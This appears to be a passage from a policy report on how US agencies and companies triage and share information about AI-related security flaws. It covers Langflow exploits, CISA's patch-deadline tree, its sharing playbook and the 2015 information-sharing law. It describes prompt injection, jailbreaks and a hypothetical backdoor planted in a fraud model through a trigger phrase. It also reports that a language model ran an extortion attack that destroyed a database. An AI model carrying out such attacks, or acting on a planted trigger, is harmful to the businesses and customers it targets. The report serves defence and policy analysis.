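New evidence explains the change in the first row. The change in the second row is harder to explain, because the flaw hadn't changed. VulnCheck's CVSS answers of 7 April already described an attack over the network that needed no account and no help from a user, which is close to describing an attack that a script can carry out.

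### What the 2026 directive tells agencies to fix first

CISA's answers matter more now than they did in 2025. On 10 June 2026, following Executive Order 14409 on AI and security, CISA issued a binding directive to federal civilian agencies. *BOD 26-04* (2026) cites, as one reason for the change, that attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. The 2021 directive that created the KEV catalogue required agencies to concentrate on the flaws listed there. Agencies now set each deadline by answering four questions: whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether the affected system is open to the public internet, whether attackers can automate the whole attack, and whether they gain partial or total control. CISA publishes three of the answers for every CVE, and each agency determines whether its own system is exposed.

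CERT/CC's *HOW TO USE THE CISA RESPONSE TIMELINE SSVC DECISION TREE* sets out all 16 combinations, which fit into a smaller table:

| In KEV? | Exposed? | Partial control, not automatable | Partial control, automatable | Total control, not automatable | Total control, automatable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Next major upgrade | 60 days | Next major upgrade | 60 days |
| No | Yes | 60 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days |
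| Yes | No | 14 days | 14 days | 14 days | 3 days and forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | 14 days | 3 days | 3 days and forensic check | 3 days and forensic check |

Under CISA's answers of 8 April 2025, an agency with an exposed Langflow server would have had 14 days to fix the flaw, until 22 April. If CISA had rated the attack automatable from the start, the agency would have had three days, until 11 April, the day before VulnCheck listed the flaw as exploited. An agency whose server was not exposed could have waited for the next major upgrade. Under the answers of 5 May, an agency would have three days to fix the flaw and would also need to do a forensic check, whether or not its server was exposed.

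The directive includes the forensic check because a patch generally doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, as CISA explains in HSToday's *CISA Issues New Directive*. The directive is also meant to save work by letting agencies put off flaws in the top left of the table. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called in August for "ruthless prioritization" as AI models find flaws ever faster. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, recommends the same approach as a framework for private companies, which the directive doesn't bind. The directive does affect some suppliers indirectly, because FedRAMP (2026), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules mandatory by 7 December 2026.

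None of the four facts concerns consequences, so an agency's lunch-menu chatbot and its disability-claims assistant get the same deadline if both run Langflow on exposed servers. CISA's older general-purpose decision tree also includes questions about how much the organisation's mission and the public's well-being depend on the system. Those questions take judgement, and an agency with thousands of flaws to sort may reasonably prefer the four facts, which are quicker to establish.

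The tree is poorly suited to flaws in the models themselves. A jailbreak without a CVE number can't be in the catalogue. CERT/CC also rates an attack as "partial" if it offers only a low, chance-dependent opportunity for total control. A prompt injection that seldom succeeds might therefore get a longer deadline, no matter how many targets the attacker sends it to.

### Eleven more exploited flaws

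Until 2026, CVE-2025-3248 was the only Langflow flaw known to have been exploited. *Same Target, Different Playbooks*, by Reiter, Menjivar and Garrity, lists 11 more that attackers used between January and August 2026. CISA's catalogue had only six of the 12, each added between 0 and 157 days after VulnCheck listed it.

The three write for VulnCheck, which sells this kind of information and gains from looking faster than the government. The two lists may also require different levels of proof. But VulnCheck leaves real Langflow servers open as decoys to watch attackers, and these recorded more than 15,000 successful attacks through three of the flaws. Two of those three were not in CISA's catalogue, so an agency following the directive would have to answer "no" to the first question for both.

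Three of the 12 have well-documented dates:

| | CVE-2025-3248 | CVE-2026-33017 | CVE-2026-55255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What an attacker can do | Run any code without an account | Run any code without an account | Run another user's flow, with an account |
| Published | 7 April 2025 | 17 March 2026 | 23 June 2026 |
| First report or sighting of exploitation | Within 5 days | Within 20 hours | After 2 days |
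| Added to CISA's catalogue | After 28 days | After 8 days | After 14 days |

Attackers exploited the Langflow flaw within 20 hours of its disclosure, which makes it the most worrying case for anyone who sets patching deadlines. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), nobody had published working attack code, so attackers built their own from the description in Langflow's notice. The fix at that point was in a development version. SC Media's *Critical Langflow RCE vulnerability exploited within 20 hours* adds that the first successful theft of data from a decoy came just before the 25th hour. A customer who patched at the end of a three-day deadline would have done so about two days after that theft.

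The methods disagree most about CVE-2026-55255. In *Understanding Langflow CVE-2026-55255*, Clark (2026), who directs threat research at the security company Sysdig, reports seeing one attacker use it alongside CVE-2026-33017 on the same server. The attacker sent two requests through the newer flaw (scored 9.9) and put sustained effort into the older one (scored 9.3). The older flaw works on any exposed server, but to use the newer one, an attacker needs an account and the identifier of somebody else's flow, which is too long to guess.

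Clark correctly concludes that a CVSS score doesn't rank flaws by how much attackers will use them, but these two scores are weak evidence for it. Under version 3.1, a flaw that gives total control without an account scores 9.8, as CVE-2025-3248 does, so the 9.3 probably comes from the newer version 4.0 and can't be compared with the 9.9. The 9.9 had also dropped to 8.4 by July, according to SIRP's *CVE-2026-55255* (2026), because the attack's complexity was now rated "high" instead of "low".

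SIRP also gave the EPSS estimate as 0.47%. Three days earlier, CISA had confirmed exploitation and given agencies three days, until 10 July, to fix the flaw, as NVD's *CVE-2026-55255* shows. A security manager could find the same flaw rated nearly as severe as possible, very unlikely to be exploited, and due for repair within three days. Clark's advice is more helpful than any of the three. A company with its own single server should fix CVE-2026-33017 first, since CVE-2026-55255 gives an attacker nothing extra there. A company that hosts Langflow for many customers should treat CVE-2026-55255 as urgent, because it lets one customer reach another's data and keys.

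Clark published this account on 26 June, one day after seeing the attack. CISA listed the flaw 11 days later and updated the public record with a link to Clark's post. The agency apparently relied at least partly on a company's public blog post, which needs no special legal protection. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) told defenders to search for the indicators Sysdig had published.

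### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software risks, has proposed a scoring system called AIVSS that accounts for what an AI agent can do. In the 2025 draft, an assessor rates ten features of the agent at 0, 0.5 or 1, including how far it acts without approval, which tools it can use and whether it keeps a memory. The system averages the total of these ratings with the flaw's CVSS score and lowers the result somewhat if nobody is known to have exploited the flaw.

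A Langflow flow that only answers questions from a manual might rate 2 out of 10 for the agent's powers. Averaging that with a CVSS score of 9.8 for the flaw gives 5.9. A flow that issues refunds and emails customers unsupervised might rate 8, which gives 8.9. The method separates two servers that CVSS treats alike, but the lower score is misleading for this flaw because the attacker controls the whole server whatever the agent was allowed to do. The method suits prompt injection better, since the harm there depends on the agent's powers.

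### Losses to businesses

In July 2026, more than a year after the fix, Sysdig described an extortion attack that began at a Langflow server still vulnerable to CVE-2025-3248. A language model ran the entire operation, moving on to its real target and destructively attacking a database. A business attacked this way loses income while its systems are down and may lose the data permanently.

Most attacks on Langflow are less visible. Flows commonly contain keys for language models, cloud accounts and databases, and attackers can steal these keys and sell them or use them at the owner's expense. The business must then update Langflow and do the more expensive work of replacing every key that its flows held and checking each system those keys opened.

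Assessing the damage requires knowing which version was running, what the flows connected to, what the attacker copied, how long the systems were down and what the clean-up cost. The business has most of this information. Its model developer and cloud provider can see where a stolen key was used, and insurers and incident-response firms know the costs. Contracts usually prevent these outside firms from disclosing what they know, and a business's lawyers seldom want to share a written account of the failure. Sometimes the evidence is missing. One attacker on a VulnCheck decoy switched off the server's audit log 15 days before moving on to another machine, and a real business might never have found out what happened in those two weeks.

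Even a rough estimate of the total loss runs into trouble. Suppose that 98% of successful attacks cost the business $10,000 for clean-up and new keys, and the other 2% are extortion attacks that cost $2 million. The average is then $49,800, of which the rare extortion cases make up four-fifths. Suppose also that an exposed and unpatched server has a 30% chance of a successful attack within a year. All these numbers are assumptions. The expected yearly loss for all businesses together is:

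exposed servers × share unpatched × 0.30 × $49,800

The number of exposed servers is uncertain. Help Net Security's *RCE flaw in tool for building AI agents exploited by attackers (CVE-2025-3248)* (2025) reported about 470 in May 2025, without knowing how many had the fix. Clark wrote of about 7,000 servers under attack through CVE-2026-33017 a year later. Some of the difference must be growth, and the two counts may have used different methods. The expected loss varies accordingly:

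| Exposed servers | 10% unpatched | 50% unpatched | 90% unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 470 | $0.7 million | $3.5 million | $6.3 million |
| 7,000 | $10.5 million | $52.3 million | $94.1 million |

The highest figure is 134 times the lowest, although all the figures use the same cost and likelihood of an attack. Better counting would help only up to a point, because anyone can download Langflow and its makers have no full customer list, whereas Microsoft has one for Copilot. Internet scans also miss servers inside company networks, which an intruder can still reach from another machine. VulnCheck could say only that "hundreds" of vulnerable servers remained online in August 2026.

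A business that knows its own server is exposed and unpatched can decide to update without knowing the total. Under these assumptions, its expected loss is about $15,000 a year, far more than an update costs. An insurer setting prices or an agency deciding whether a flaw deserves a national warning does need the total, and neither can work it out from public information.

### Losses to consumers

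The estimate also leaves out harm to anyone other than the businesses that run Langflow. For example, a clinic might connect a booking assistant built with Langflow to its patient database, though the patients never chose Langflow and have probably not heard of it. An attacker who steals the database key can copy names, birth dates and medical notes, which a criminal can later use to open accounts or write a convincing message that appears to come from the clinic.

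Patients also depend on the clinic to tell them about a breach. Many breach laws require a business to notify people when it loses their personal data, but a database key isn't personal data. If the clinic finds that someone stole the key but has no logs to show whether the thief used it, it may decide it has nothing to announce. Patients who aren't told won't know to watch their accounts or be suspicious of messages that appear to come from the clinic.

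An assessor would have to connect the stolen records with later fraud. The clinic knows whose records the key could open, and banks know which customers reported fraud, but a bank rarely learns where a thief got a birth date. Privacy rules make the clinic and the banks cautious about sharing lists of names, and the clinic's list could also be used as evidence against it. Published accounts of Langflow attacks therefore describe servers and keys but don't give the number of people harmed.

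Some of the harm falls on people with no link to Langflow. *Langflow Exploited to Build Custom DDoS Gafgyt Botnets* (Cashdollar, 2026) describes attackers who used CVE-2025-3248 to install software that floods other organisations' websites with traffic. The owner of the infected server may notice only that it is slow, while customers of an unrelated shop or bank can't reach its site. The owner has little financial reason to install the update quickly for those customers' sake.

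### Losses to government

A government agency can lose data and money in the same ways, but people usually can't get its services elsewhere when they stop. If a benefits office uses a flow to sort applications, an attack delays payments to people who may have no savings. Taking the server offline for the directive's forensic check also delays payments, so a three-day deadline can harm applicants even when no attacker got in.

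Damage to national security depends heavily on who the attacker is, but the flaw's CVSS score is 9.8 regardless. Clark and the VulnCheck researchers both judged that the attackers they watched wanted money. Such an attacker could sell a key to an agency's personnel database, possibly to a foreign intelligence service.

An assessor would need to know which agencies run Langflow, what their flows can reach, and whether the attackers' servers match those of known foreign operations. Agencies know the first two but have good reason to keep them private, because attackers could use a list of unpatched agencies to choose targets. Intelligence services know the third and usually classify it. The directive also exempts national security systems and some systems of the Department of War and the intelligence community, so its deadlines don't cover the most sensitive networks.

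Governments also depend on companies that run power grids, hospitals and payment systems. CISA can order a civilian agency to repair its Langflow server within three days, but it can only encourage a power company to do the same, and it may not know that the company runs Langflow.

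## The US government's 2025 playbook for sharing AI security information

CISA often doesn't know which AI systems a bank or a power company runs, or what has gone wrong with them. In January 2025 it published a playbook for companies to share this information voluntarily. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook Fact Sheet* (2025) summarises the process and includes a checklist of what to report. CISA wrote it for companies that build AI systems and for businesses that only use them.

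Reports go to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), a partnership of companies and agencies that CISA launched in August 2021. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2021), its first partners included Microsoft, Google, AT&T and the security company CrowdStrike, and it first worked on ransomware and attacks on cloud providers. Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, offered companies context in return for their reports. CISA could compare what one company saw on its network with what police, intelligence services and other companies had seen.

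CISA's playbook covers only security, leaving out fairness and risks to life, health, property and the environment. If someone tampers with a hospital's diagnostic model, the hospital can report the tampering to the collaborative but must handle the danger to patients under its own procedures.

### Two exercises

CISA developed the playbook through two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an invented incident. More than 50 experts attended the first, a four-hour exercise in June 2024 at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia. CISA named 13 companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and several start-ups that sell protection for AI systems. It also named five government bodies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency. CISA did not name Google or Anthropic, but it mentioned "other leading technology firms".

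Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, hosted the second exercise in San Francisco in September 2024. The exercise tested a draft of the playbook and brought in critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their operations. CISA reported that about 150 specialists took part in the two exercises combined.

The participants worked through a multistage attack involving an AI-enabled system. CISA kept the details private at first. It later posted the first scenario, but not the second, on its page *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*.

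In 2024, the government and AI companies lacked a list of contacts. Clayton Romans, then the collaborative's associate director, said in Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* that the first exercise helped CISA and the companies work out whom to call at each other's organizations. Cisco's *Enhancing AI Security Incident Response Through Collaborative Exercises*, written by a participant, adds that they also needed secure ways to exchange information quickly, more trust between companies and government, and better protection for the open-source models and code libraries that attackers target. Neither account includes measurements, such as how long a warning took to get from one company to another, so it is hard to judge how much the playbook helped.

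### From a report to a warning

CISA asks its partners to share information "early and often", including trends and drafts of research they are about to publish. To report an incident or vulnerability, a partner emails the checklist to the collaborative, or fills in CISA's encrypted web form and then emails to say so. Companies outside the collaborative can write to a general address. Attack code that isn't yet widely known should go through CISA's vulnerability form because it is too sensitive for email.

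CISA's staff first triage the report by deciding how urgent it is and who should handle it. They then check it, combine it with other reports, add what the agency knows from elsewhere, and remove details that identify the sender. CISA can then publish the result or work on the problem with a smaller group of partners. At any stage, the staff can ask the sender or other partners for more information.

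CISA can share the information with companies, federal agencies, state and local governments or foreign partners, as far as the report's Traffic Light Protocol label allows. It might notify victims, send out ways of detecting the attack, coordinate action against the attackers' servers, or do several of these at once. The 2015 Act protects what companies send only if it counts as a "cyber threat indicator" or a "defensive measure".

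### A poisoned model at a bank

Imagine a bank that uses a model from a public website to screen payments for fraud. An investigator notices that 41 payments from hacked accounts all had the phrase "orchid renewal" in the reference line, and that the model approved every one. When the bank's staff remove the phrase and run the payments again, the model flags 38 of them. Someone has poisoned the model so that it approves payments containing the phrase.

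The bank could fill in the nine parts of the checklist like this:

| Part of the checklist | What CISA asks for | The bank's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Incident or vulnerability, CVE number, source, confidence | Incident; no CVE number; the bank's own staff saw it; confirmed |
| First detection | Method, indicators, dates | Investigator spotted a shared phrase; fingerprint of the model file; 11 recipient accounts; 3 to 19 March |
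| System and network vulnerabilities | Flaws that attackers are using, public attack code | None known |
| Affected AI systems | Model's name, version, task, source, developer and training data; connected software | Fraud-screening model, version 2.1, from a public website; training data unknown |
| Affected users | Number, location, type and severity of harm | 36 customers in two states; financial; moderate |
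| Broader impacts | Spread to other systems, effects on suppliers and sectors | No sign of spread; other banks may use the same file |
| Mitigations | Status and method | Returned to version 2.0 on 20 March |
| Attribution | Attacker's identity, tools and techniques; confidence | Attacker unknown; model poisoning, with its name in the ATLAS catalogue |
| Technical data | Hostile input, the model's response, whether the attack is new | The phrase; results with and without it; not seen before |

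These nine parts contain 59 items, more than any form Longpre and colleagues compared. But CISA accepts incomplete reports, so the bank could send the phrase and the file's fingerprint on the first day and the rest later.

Some of the items suit an ordinary break-in better than an attack on a model. CISA asks about changed file extensions and odd entries in the Windows registry, a settings database, but doesn't ask how often an attack succeeds. The success rate would matter for a prompt injection that rarely works, though it matters little for the bank, whose model fails every time it sees the phrase.

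The checklist also has no line for a Traffic Light Protocol label, so the bank has to add one. If it chose RED, the people at CISA who read the report couldn't pass it on, and other banks with the same file wouldn't be warned. GREEN would let CISA warn them without publishing a notice. CLEAR would allow publication, but the phrase is built into the model, so any criminal who read the notice could use the phrase against a bank that hadn't yet replaced the file. The bank could reasonably mark the phrase and fingerprint GREEN, and the details of its customers' losses AMBER+STRICT, which would keep them inside CISA.

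### No deadlines and many kinds of partner

The playbook sets no deadlines for CISA. Suppose the bank's customers lost $1.3 million over the 17 days of the attack, or about $76,000 a day. If criminals were stealing at the same rate from ten other banks with the same file, those banks' customers would lose about $760,000 for each day CISA took to send a warning.

CISA recommends that software vendors reply within two or three business days. It could adopt the same deadline for confirming that a report has arrived and saying whether other banks have been told. There is a case for leaving out a deadline for the analysis itself, since rushing it can produce a false warning, like the Chromium entry that CISA had to withdraw.

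Slow responses would also discourage companies from reporting. By the time the bank fills in the checklist, it has already fixed its own problem. In return, it can hope for a warning when another bank is the first victim, but that warning is of little use if it arrives three weeks late.

Lucas, the exercise participant who found "information sharing" too broad a problem, doubted that one arrangement could suit everyone in the collaborative. Lucas pointed out that its members can include a company's customers, competitors and suppliers, and that companies may view the Department of Justice differently from the Department of Defense. The bank would want the model's developer to have every technical detail, but it might not want a rival bank to know how much its customers lost. It might also hesitate to give prosecutors a document about weaknesses in its fraud controls. Lucas added that even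 government agencies sometimes have trouble sharing information with one another.

Lucas suggested starting with what information each party lacks and how it would benefit from having it, then writing narrower rules for sharing and for removing sensitive details. For the bank, such a rule might cover only poisoned model files. A bank that found one would send the file's fingerprint to the other banks and the website within a day, without customer data or an account of the losses. Banks could agree to this more easily than to a 59-item checklist, but a separate rule for every type of attack would soon become unmanageable.

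The playbook's labels and its promise of anonymity partly address this criticism, because the bank can limit who sees its report. CISA also tells companies what it wants to know, but it is less specific about what a bank, a cloud provider or a model developer would each receive in return. Lucas supported the collaborative's AI work and accepted that it had to start somewhere.

### CISA after the playbook

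Easterly left CISA in January 2025, the month the playbook came out. About 1,000 people, roughly a third of the agency's staff, left in the first months of President Trump's second term. According to an internal memo cited in IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*, virtually all of CISA's senior officials had left. Many of the government contacts that companies made at the 2024 exercises have therefore probably left too.

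The departures also affected work similar to what the playbook requires. *Lawmakers call for investigation into impact of CISA staffing cuts* (Greig, 2026) reports that CISA lost David Stern, the driving force behind its ransomware notifications. Notifying victims is one of the actions CISA lists in the playbook. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that the cuts also included members of the agency's red teams, who simulate attacks to find weaknesses. The published totals cover the whole agency, so they don't show how many people remain to handle reports about AI. In August 2026, five Democratic members of Congress asked the Government Accountability Office to investigate how the cuts had affected CISA's work.

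CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Easterly left, and Nick Andersen has been acting director since February 2026. The White House withdrew its first nominee, Sean Plankey, in April 2026 after senators opposed him, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Nominates Palantir’s LoSapio to Lead CISA*. On 9 November it nominated Michael LoSapio, the head of information security at the software company Palantir. CyberScoop's *Dems call CISA nominee ‘disqualified’ after nomination hearing* notes that he has little time to win a vote before Democrats take control of Congress in January.

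State and local governments have lost some of their support as well. Since 2010, the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) had been their main source of threat information and round-the-clock monitoring. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, which oversees CISA, suspended the federal funding that Congress had required for the center. The department said it would move to a "new model" of support. In a letter dated 7 May 2026, Senator Charles Schumer asked the department to explain by 1 July how it would share information with the states about vulnerabilities that AI models find (Senate Democrats, 2026).

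Small towns and counties have the most to lose. A county that used the bank's poisoned model to screen benefit claims might have no staff who could search for the file's fingerprint. The MS-ISAC could seek other funding, such as membership fees, but these governments would find the fees hardest to pay.

Some companies want industry to take a larger role. *New cybersecurity industry coalition aims to lead US critical infrastructure protection* (Geller, 2026) describes the Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, whose main goal is to change how the country plans for a major cybersecurity crisis.

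### The government's case

The administration argues that CISA had strayed from its purpose. ITPro's *US lawmakers say CISA cuts raise ‘serious concerns about the agency's ability’* reports that the White House, in its 2027 budget proposal, accused the agency of taking part in censorship. The White House said the cuts would remove duplicate programmes and let CISA concentrate on defending federal networks and working with critical infrastructure operators. The playbook supports CISA's work with those operators, so it could in principle benefit from the change.

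But the proposal would also cut CISA's work with outside organisations and on critical infrastructure, according to MeriTalk's *Trump’s CISA Nominee Faces Senate Scrutiny Over Budget Cuts, AI Threats*. MeriTalk reports cuts of $385 million and about 867 positions, while ITPro reports about $700 million and 900 jobs. At his hearing on 19 November, LoSapio wouldn't say whether he would ask for more money. He said he would first look for gaps, and that spending on the right solutions matters more than the total.

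In late November 2026 the White House said that CISA had added more than 200 people to critical roles and expected to add more than 400 others in the coming months. If 1,000 people left and 600 arrive, the agency will still be about 400 short of its size in January 2025. Eliminating 867 positions while hiring 600 people seems contradictory, but may be less so if many of those positions are already vacant. New staff also take time to become useful. About 250 prospective employees were waiting for security clearances in September, and companies will have to get to know their new contacts.

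CISA published its new strategy, *CISA 2030*, on 26 October 2026. The strategy requires the agency to begin reviewing its core services within 60 days, by 25 December, and to report on its progress within a year. ExecutiveGov's *Palantir CISO Michael LoSapio Nominated to Lead CISA* says the strategy also calls for more capacity in CISA's ten regional offices. That could help local governments that relied on the MS-ISAC.

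CISA can still issue warnings. In July 2026 it identified a threat to water systems and sent staff to brief states, including Michigan. Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan raised this at LoSapio's hearing because the 2027 budget would cut the programmes that deliver such warnings.

It is much less clear whether anyone has used the AI playbook. There appears to be no public account of a company sending a report through it, or of a resulting warning. This is only weak evidence that nobody has used it, because CISA promises to keep senders anonymous and many reports would carry labels that prevent publication.

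## The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 and its legal protections

The bank with the poisoned fraud model would probably show its report to a lawyer before sending it to CISA, because the report describes how thieves got past the bank's controls and others could use it against the bank. Customers could sue the bank for sharing their details, and shareholders could sue over the losses. Competition authorities could ask why it was exchanging information with rival banks. A banking regulator could treat the report as evidence of weak controls, and a journalist could request CISA's copy under the Freedom of Information Act. If the bank's lawyers ran the investigation, showing their findings to outsiders could end attorney-client privilege, which keeps legal advice out of court. The bank could lose trade secret protection by describing how the fraud model works, and privacy laws may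 forbid it to disclose customers' records at all.

Companies had much less protection from these risks before 2015. *America's AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives the ILOVEYOU virus as an example. In May 2000, an information-sharing body for the financial industry learned of the virus hours before the government did but didn't alert agencies directly. The virus eventually reached an estimated 10% of the devices on the internet. CNAS presents the failure to alert agencies as a result of companies' legal fears, though the body may not have known whom to call.

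The 2015 Act lets companies share two kinds of information, "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures", with one another and with the government. Sharing is voluntary, and agencies may not make it a condition of a federal contract or grant. The provisions in the U.S. Code deal with the bank's risks like this:

| Risk | Protection under the Act | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits over sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss them | Customers can still sue over the breach itself |
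| Antitrust claims | Companies may exchange indicators and defensive measures, and help one another against an attack | They may not exchange prices, costs, customer lists or competitive plans |
| Regulators | No government may use the information to regulate or penalise lawful activity | It may inform new cybersecurity rules |
| Public-records requests | Agencies must refuse them | A criminal trial may require disclosure |
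| Loss of privilege or trade secrets | Giving information to the federal government waives neither | The Act has no matching rule for giving it to another company |
| Privacy law | Companies may share "notwithstanding any other provision of law" | They must first remove some personal information |

### Conditions for protection

The rule about regulators may help the bank less than it expects. It covers only lawful activity and activity under mandatory standards, so it might not protect the bank if its fraud controls broke banking law. The regulator can also demand the same facts directly, because the Act leaves reporting duties in place.

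A company that shares indicators with the federal government is generally protected from lawsuits only if it uses the Department of Homeland Security's process, which accepts indicators by email, web form or automated feed. There are exceptions for follow-up discussions and for a regulated company's communications with its regulator. CISA (2024) also discusses ISACs and other department programmes as ways into this process. A company that emailed the FBI first would keep its privilege and its exemption from public-records requests, but it could lose its protection from lawsuits.

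Prosecutors can use some of the information that companies share under the Act. Agencies may use it for cybersecurity, to respond to a specific threat of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, and to protect minors from serious threats. They may also use it to prosecute fraud, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets. A company that reports a theft may welcome this less if one of its own employees helped the thieves.

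Under the U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats*, a company must remove information only if it knows the information is personal and the information isn't directly related to a threat. It can check for such information by hand or with software. The bank could leave in the names on the 11 accounts that received the stolen money, but it would have to remove the names of customers who had nothing to do with the attack. The duty to remove personal information is narrower than summaries of the Act suggest. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026), for example, says only that companies must remove it.

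This is harder with records from an AI assistant than with a list of server addresses. An employee's conversation with the assistant might run to 40 pages, with the attack in one paragraph and a question about a sister's surgery in another. Software that searches for names and account numbers could miss the question about surgery. The company would probably not have broken the rule, since it didn't know the passage was there, but the sister's medical information would still be in a government database.

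Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, notes that recipients must secure indicators against unauthorised access. They must also obey any lawful restriction the sender puts on an indicator. A Traffic Light Protocol label normally has no legal force, but it could count as such a restriction when the indicator is shared under the Act. An ISAC member that forwarded an AMBER warning might then lose its legal protection as well as its colleagues' trust. The Act doesn't require recipients to act on a warning, so a developer can receive the wording of an attack and ignore it without violating the Act.

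The Act's effect on contracts is less clear. Courts must dismiss lawsuits over sharing, but the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption* leaves contracts and terms of service unchanged. Suppose an AI developer promises to keep a business customer's prompts confidential, then shares one that contains an attack. The customer could argue that the promise still binds the developer, while the developer could argue that the court must dismiss the lawsuit. A developer can avoid the dispute by writing an exception into its contracts that allows it to share attacks.

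### Six kinds of AI information

All these protections apply only to information that fits one of two definitions. Under the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024), a cyber threat indicator is "information that is necessary to describe or identify" any item on a list that includes "a method of defeating a security control or exploitation of a security vulnerability", the vulnerability itself, suspicious probing, remote control of a hacked system and the harm from an incident. The last item is any other attribute of a threat, provided that no other law forbids disclosing it.

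A defensive measure is an "action, device, procedure, signature, technique, or other measure" that "detects, prevents, or mitigates a known or suspected cybersecurity threat or security vulnerability". The definition excludes measures that destroy or substantially harm someone else's system without consent, so a company can't use the Act to justify hacking its attacker.

Both definitions rely on narrower terms. A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system or the information in it. A vulnerability is an attribute of "hardware, software, process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat such a control. A cybersecurity threat is an action that may result in an unauthorised effort to harm the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The term excludes speech protected by the First Amendment and actions that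 only violate consumer terms of service.

CISA didn't specify in its playbook which AI-related information meets these definitions. According to CNAS, the government's guidance on the Act, updated in November 2025, doesn't mention AI at all. A plain reading of the definitions gives these answers:

| Item | Covered? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker's server address | Yes | It identifies probing or remote control of a hacked system |
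| The text of a prompt injection that steals data | Very probably | It describes a way to defeat a security control |
| A jailbreak that yields only forbidden text | Doubtful | The system and its data are unharmed |
| The fingerprint of a poisoned dataset | Probably | Others can use it to detect tampering |
| An abusive user's account details | Depends on the abuse | Hacking is a threat, but breaking consumer terms alone is not |
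| A finding about a model's dangerous ability | Usually not | An ability is neither an attack nor a weakness in a security control |

The prompt injection in the wholesaler's invoice fits the definition well. The list of indicators includes ways of getting a legitimate user to "unwittingly enable" an attack, and the wholesaler's employee enabled this one by asking the assistant about the invoice. CISA's checklist also includes the model's response, which could contain the stolen customer list, so the wholesaler should describe what was taken and leave out the names.

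The jailbreak is much harder to fit under the Act, for much the same reason that it fits badly into the CVE system. If it yields instructions for a weapon, it leaves the system and its data unharmed. The Act defines a security control by what it protects, which weakens any argument that refusal training counts as one. The developer would also be warning its rivals in order to keep people from building weapons, whereas the Act protects sharing meant to protect computer systems or their information. The developer would have a much better case if the same wording could also make an assistant reveal private files, so it should test for that before sharing.

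A poisoned dataset can qualify for the Act's protections in two ways. Its fingerprint helps identify a weakness in the model or its training process, and also serves as a signature for detecting the dataset elsewhere. It is less certain that the dataset qualifies if the person who altered the data had the right to do so. For example, an artist might change the pictures on her own website so that models trained on them produce worse images. A developer could call this poisoning, but the artist has changed only her own work, and the First Amendment may protect her doing so.

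Before sharing account details, a developer has to consider what the user did and which details other companies need. If someone used an account to attack a hospital, the account's email address and payment card could help other developers find the attacker's other accounts, but the attacker's home address might not be "necessary" to identify the threat. A long list of banned users could look like a customer list, which the Act does not allow competitors to exchange.

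Distillation is a disputed case of account abuse. A company sends a rival's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The rival may regard this as theft, but the questions can be ordinary and the model keeps working. The Act's exclusion for consumer terms may not apply to a business account, but the developer would still have to show an unauthorised effort to harm its system or information. CNAS wants Congress to explicitly protect companies that share signs of distillation, such as unusual patterns of questions. Michael Daniel, who co-wrote the CNAS article and leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a membership body for sharing threat information, said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what AI requires. He still thought the Act should cover distillation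 by name.

The Act almost certainly doesn't cover a finding that a model can help design a dangerous biological virus, because that has little to do with computer security. A finding that a model can break into company networks is more relevant, but the Act defines a threat as an action, and a model that could attack hasn't yet acted. The Act could protect the developer for sharing the individual flaws the model found or the method it used, but probably not for sharing the general conclusion that the model is good at hacking, which may be what a government most wants to know.

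Companies can usually still legally share information that the Act may not cover, but they can't count on its protection if someone sues or requests the documents. According to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026), experts told the Government Accountability Office (GAO) that uncertainty over liability is a key reason companies are reluctant to share information about AI tools. The GAO's report, *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), lists better sharing of threat information among 16 options for policymakers.

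### Private meetings between companies and agencies

The Act protects certain information, but companies and agencies also need to meet. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 generally requires groups that advise federal agencies to announce their meetings, admit the public and make their records available. If ten banks met the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to agree on a response to a poisoned AI model, criminals could learn from an open meeting which banks were still using it. In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security set up the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) and exempted it from the 1972 law, which let critical infrastructure operators and agencies meet in private and agree on advice.

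The Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC) in March 2025. A bank could still send CISA an indicator with all the protections of the 2015 Act, and it could still meet officials on its own. Groups of banks could usually exchange facts with officials too, because the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 mainly covers collective advice. The legal risk was greater if banks jointly recommended something, such as which AI models the industry should withdraw first. The 2015 Act would cover the fingerprint of a poisoned model, but it doesn't exempt the meeting from the 1972 law's open-meeting rules, so a cautious lawyer might tell a bank not to attend.

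In 2026 the department replaced CIPAC with a body called ANCHOR-CI. Companies will need time to rebuild the working relationships they had under CIPAC.

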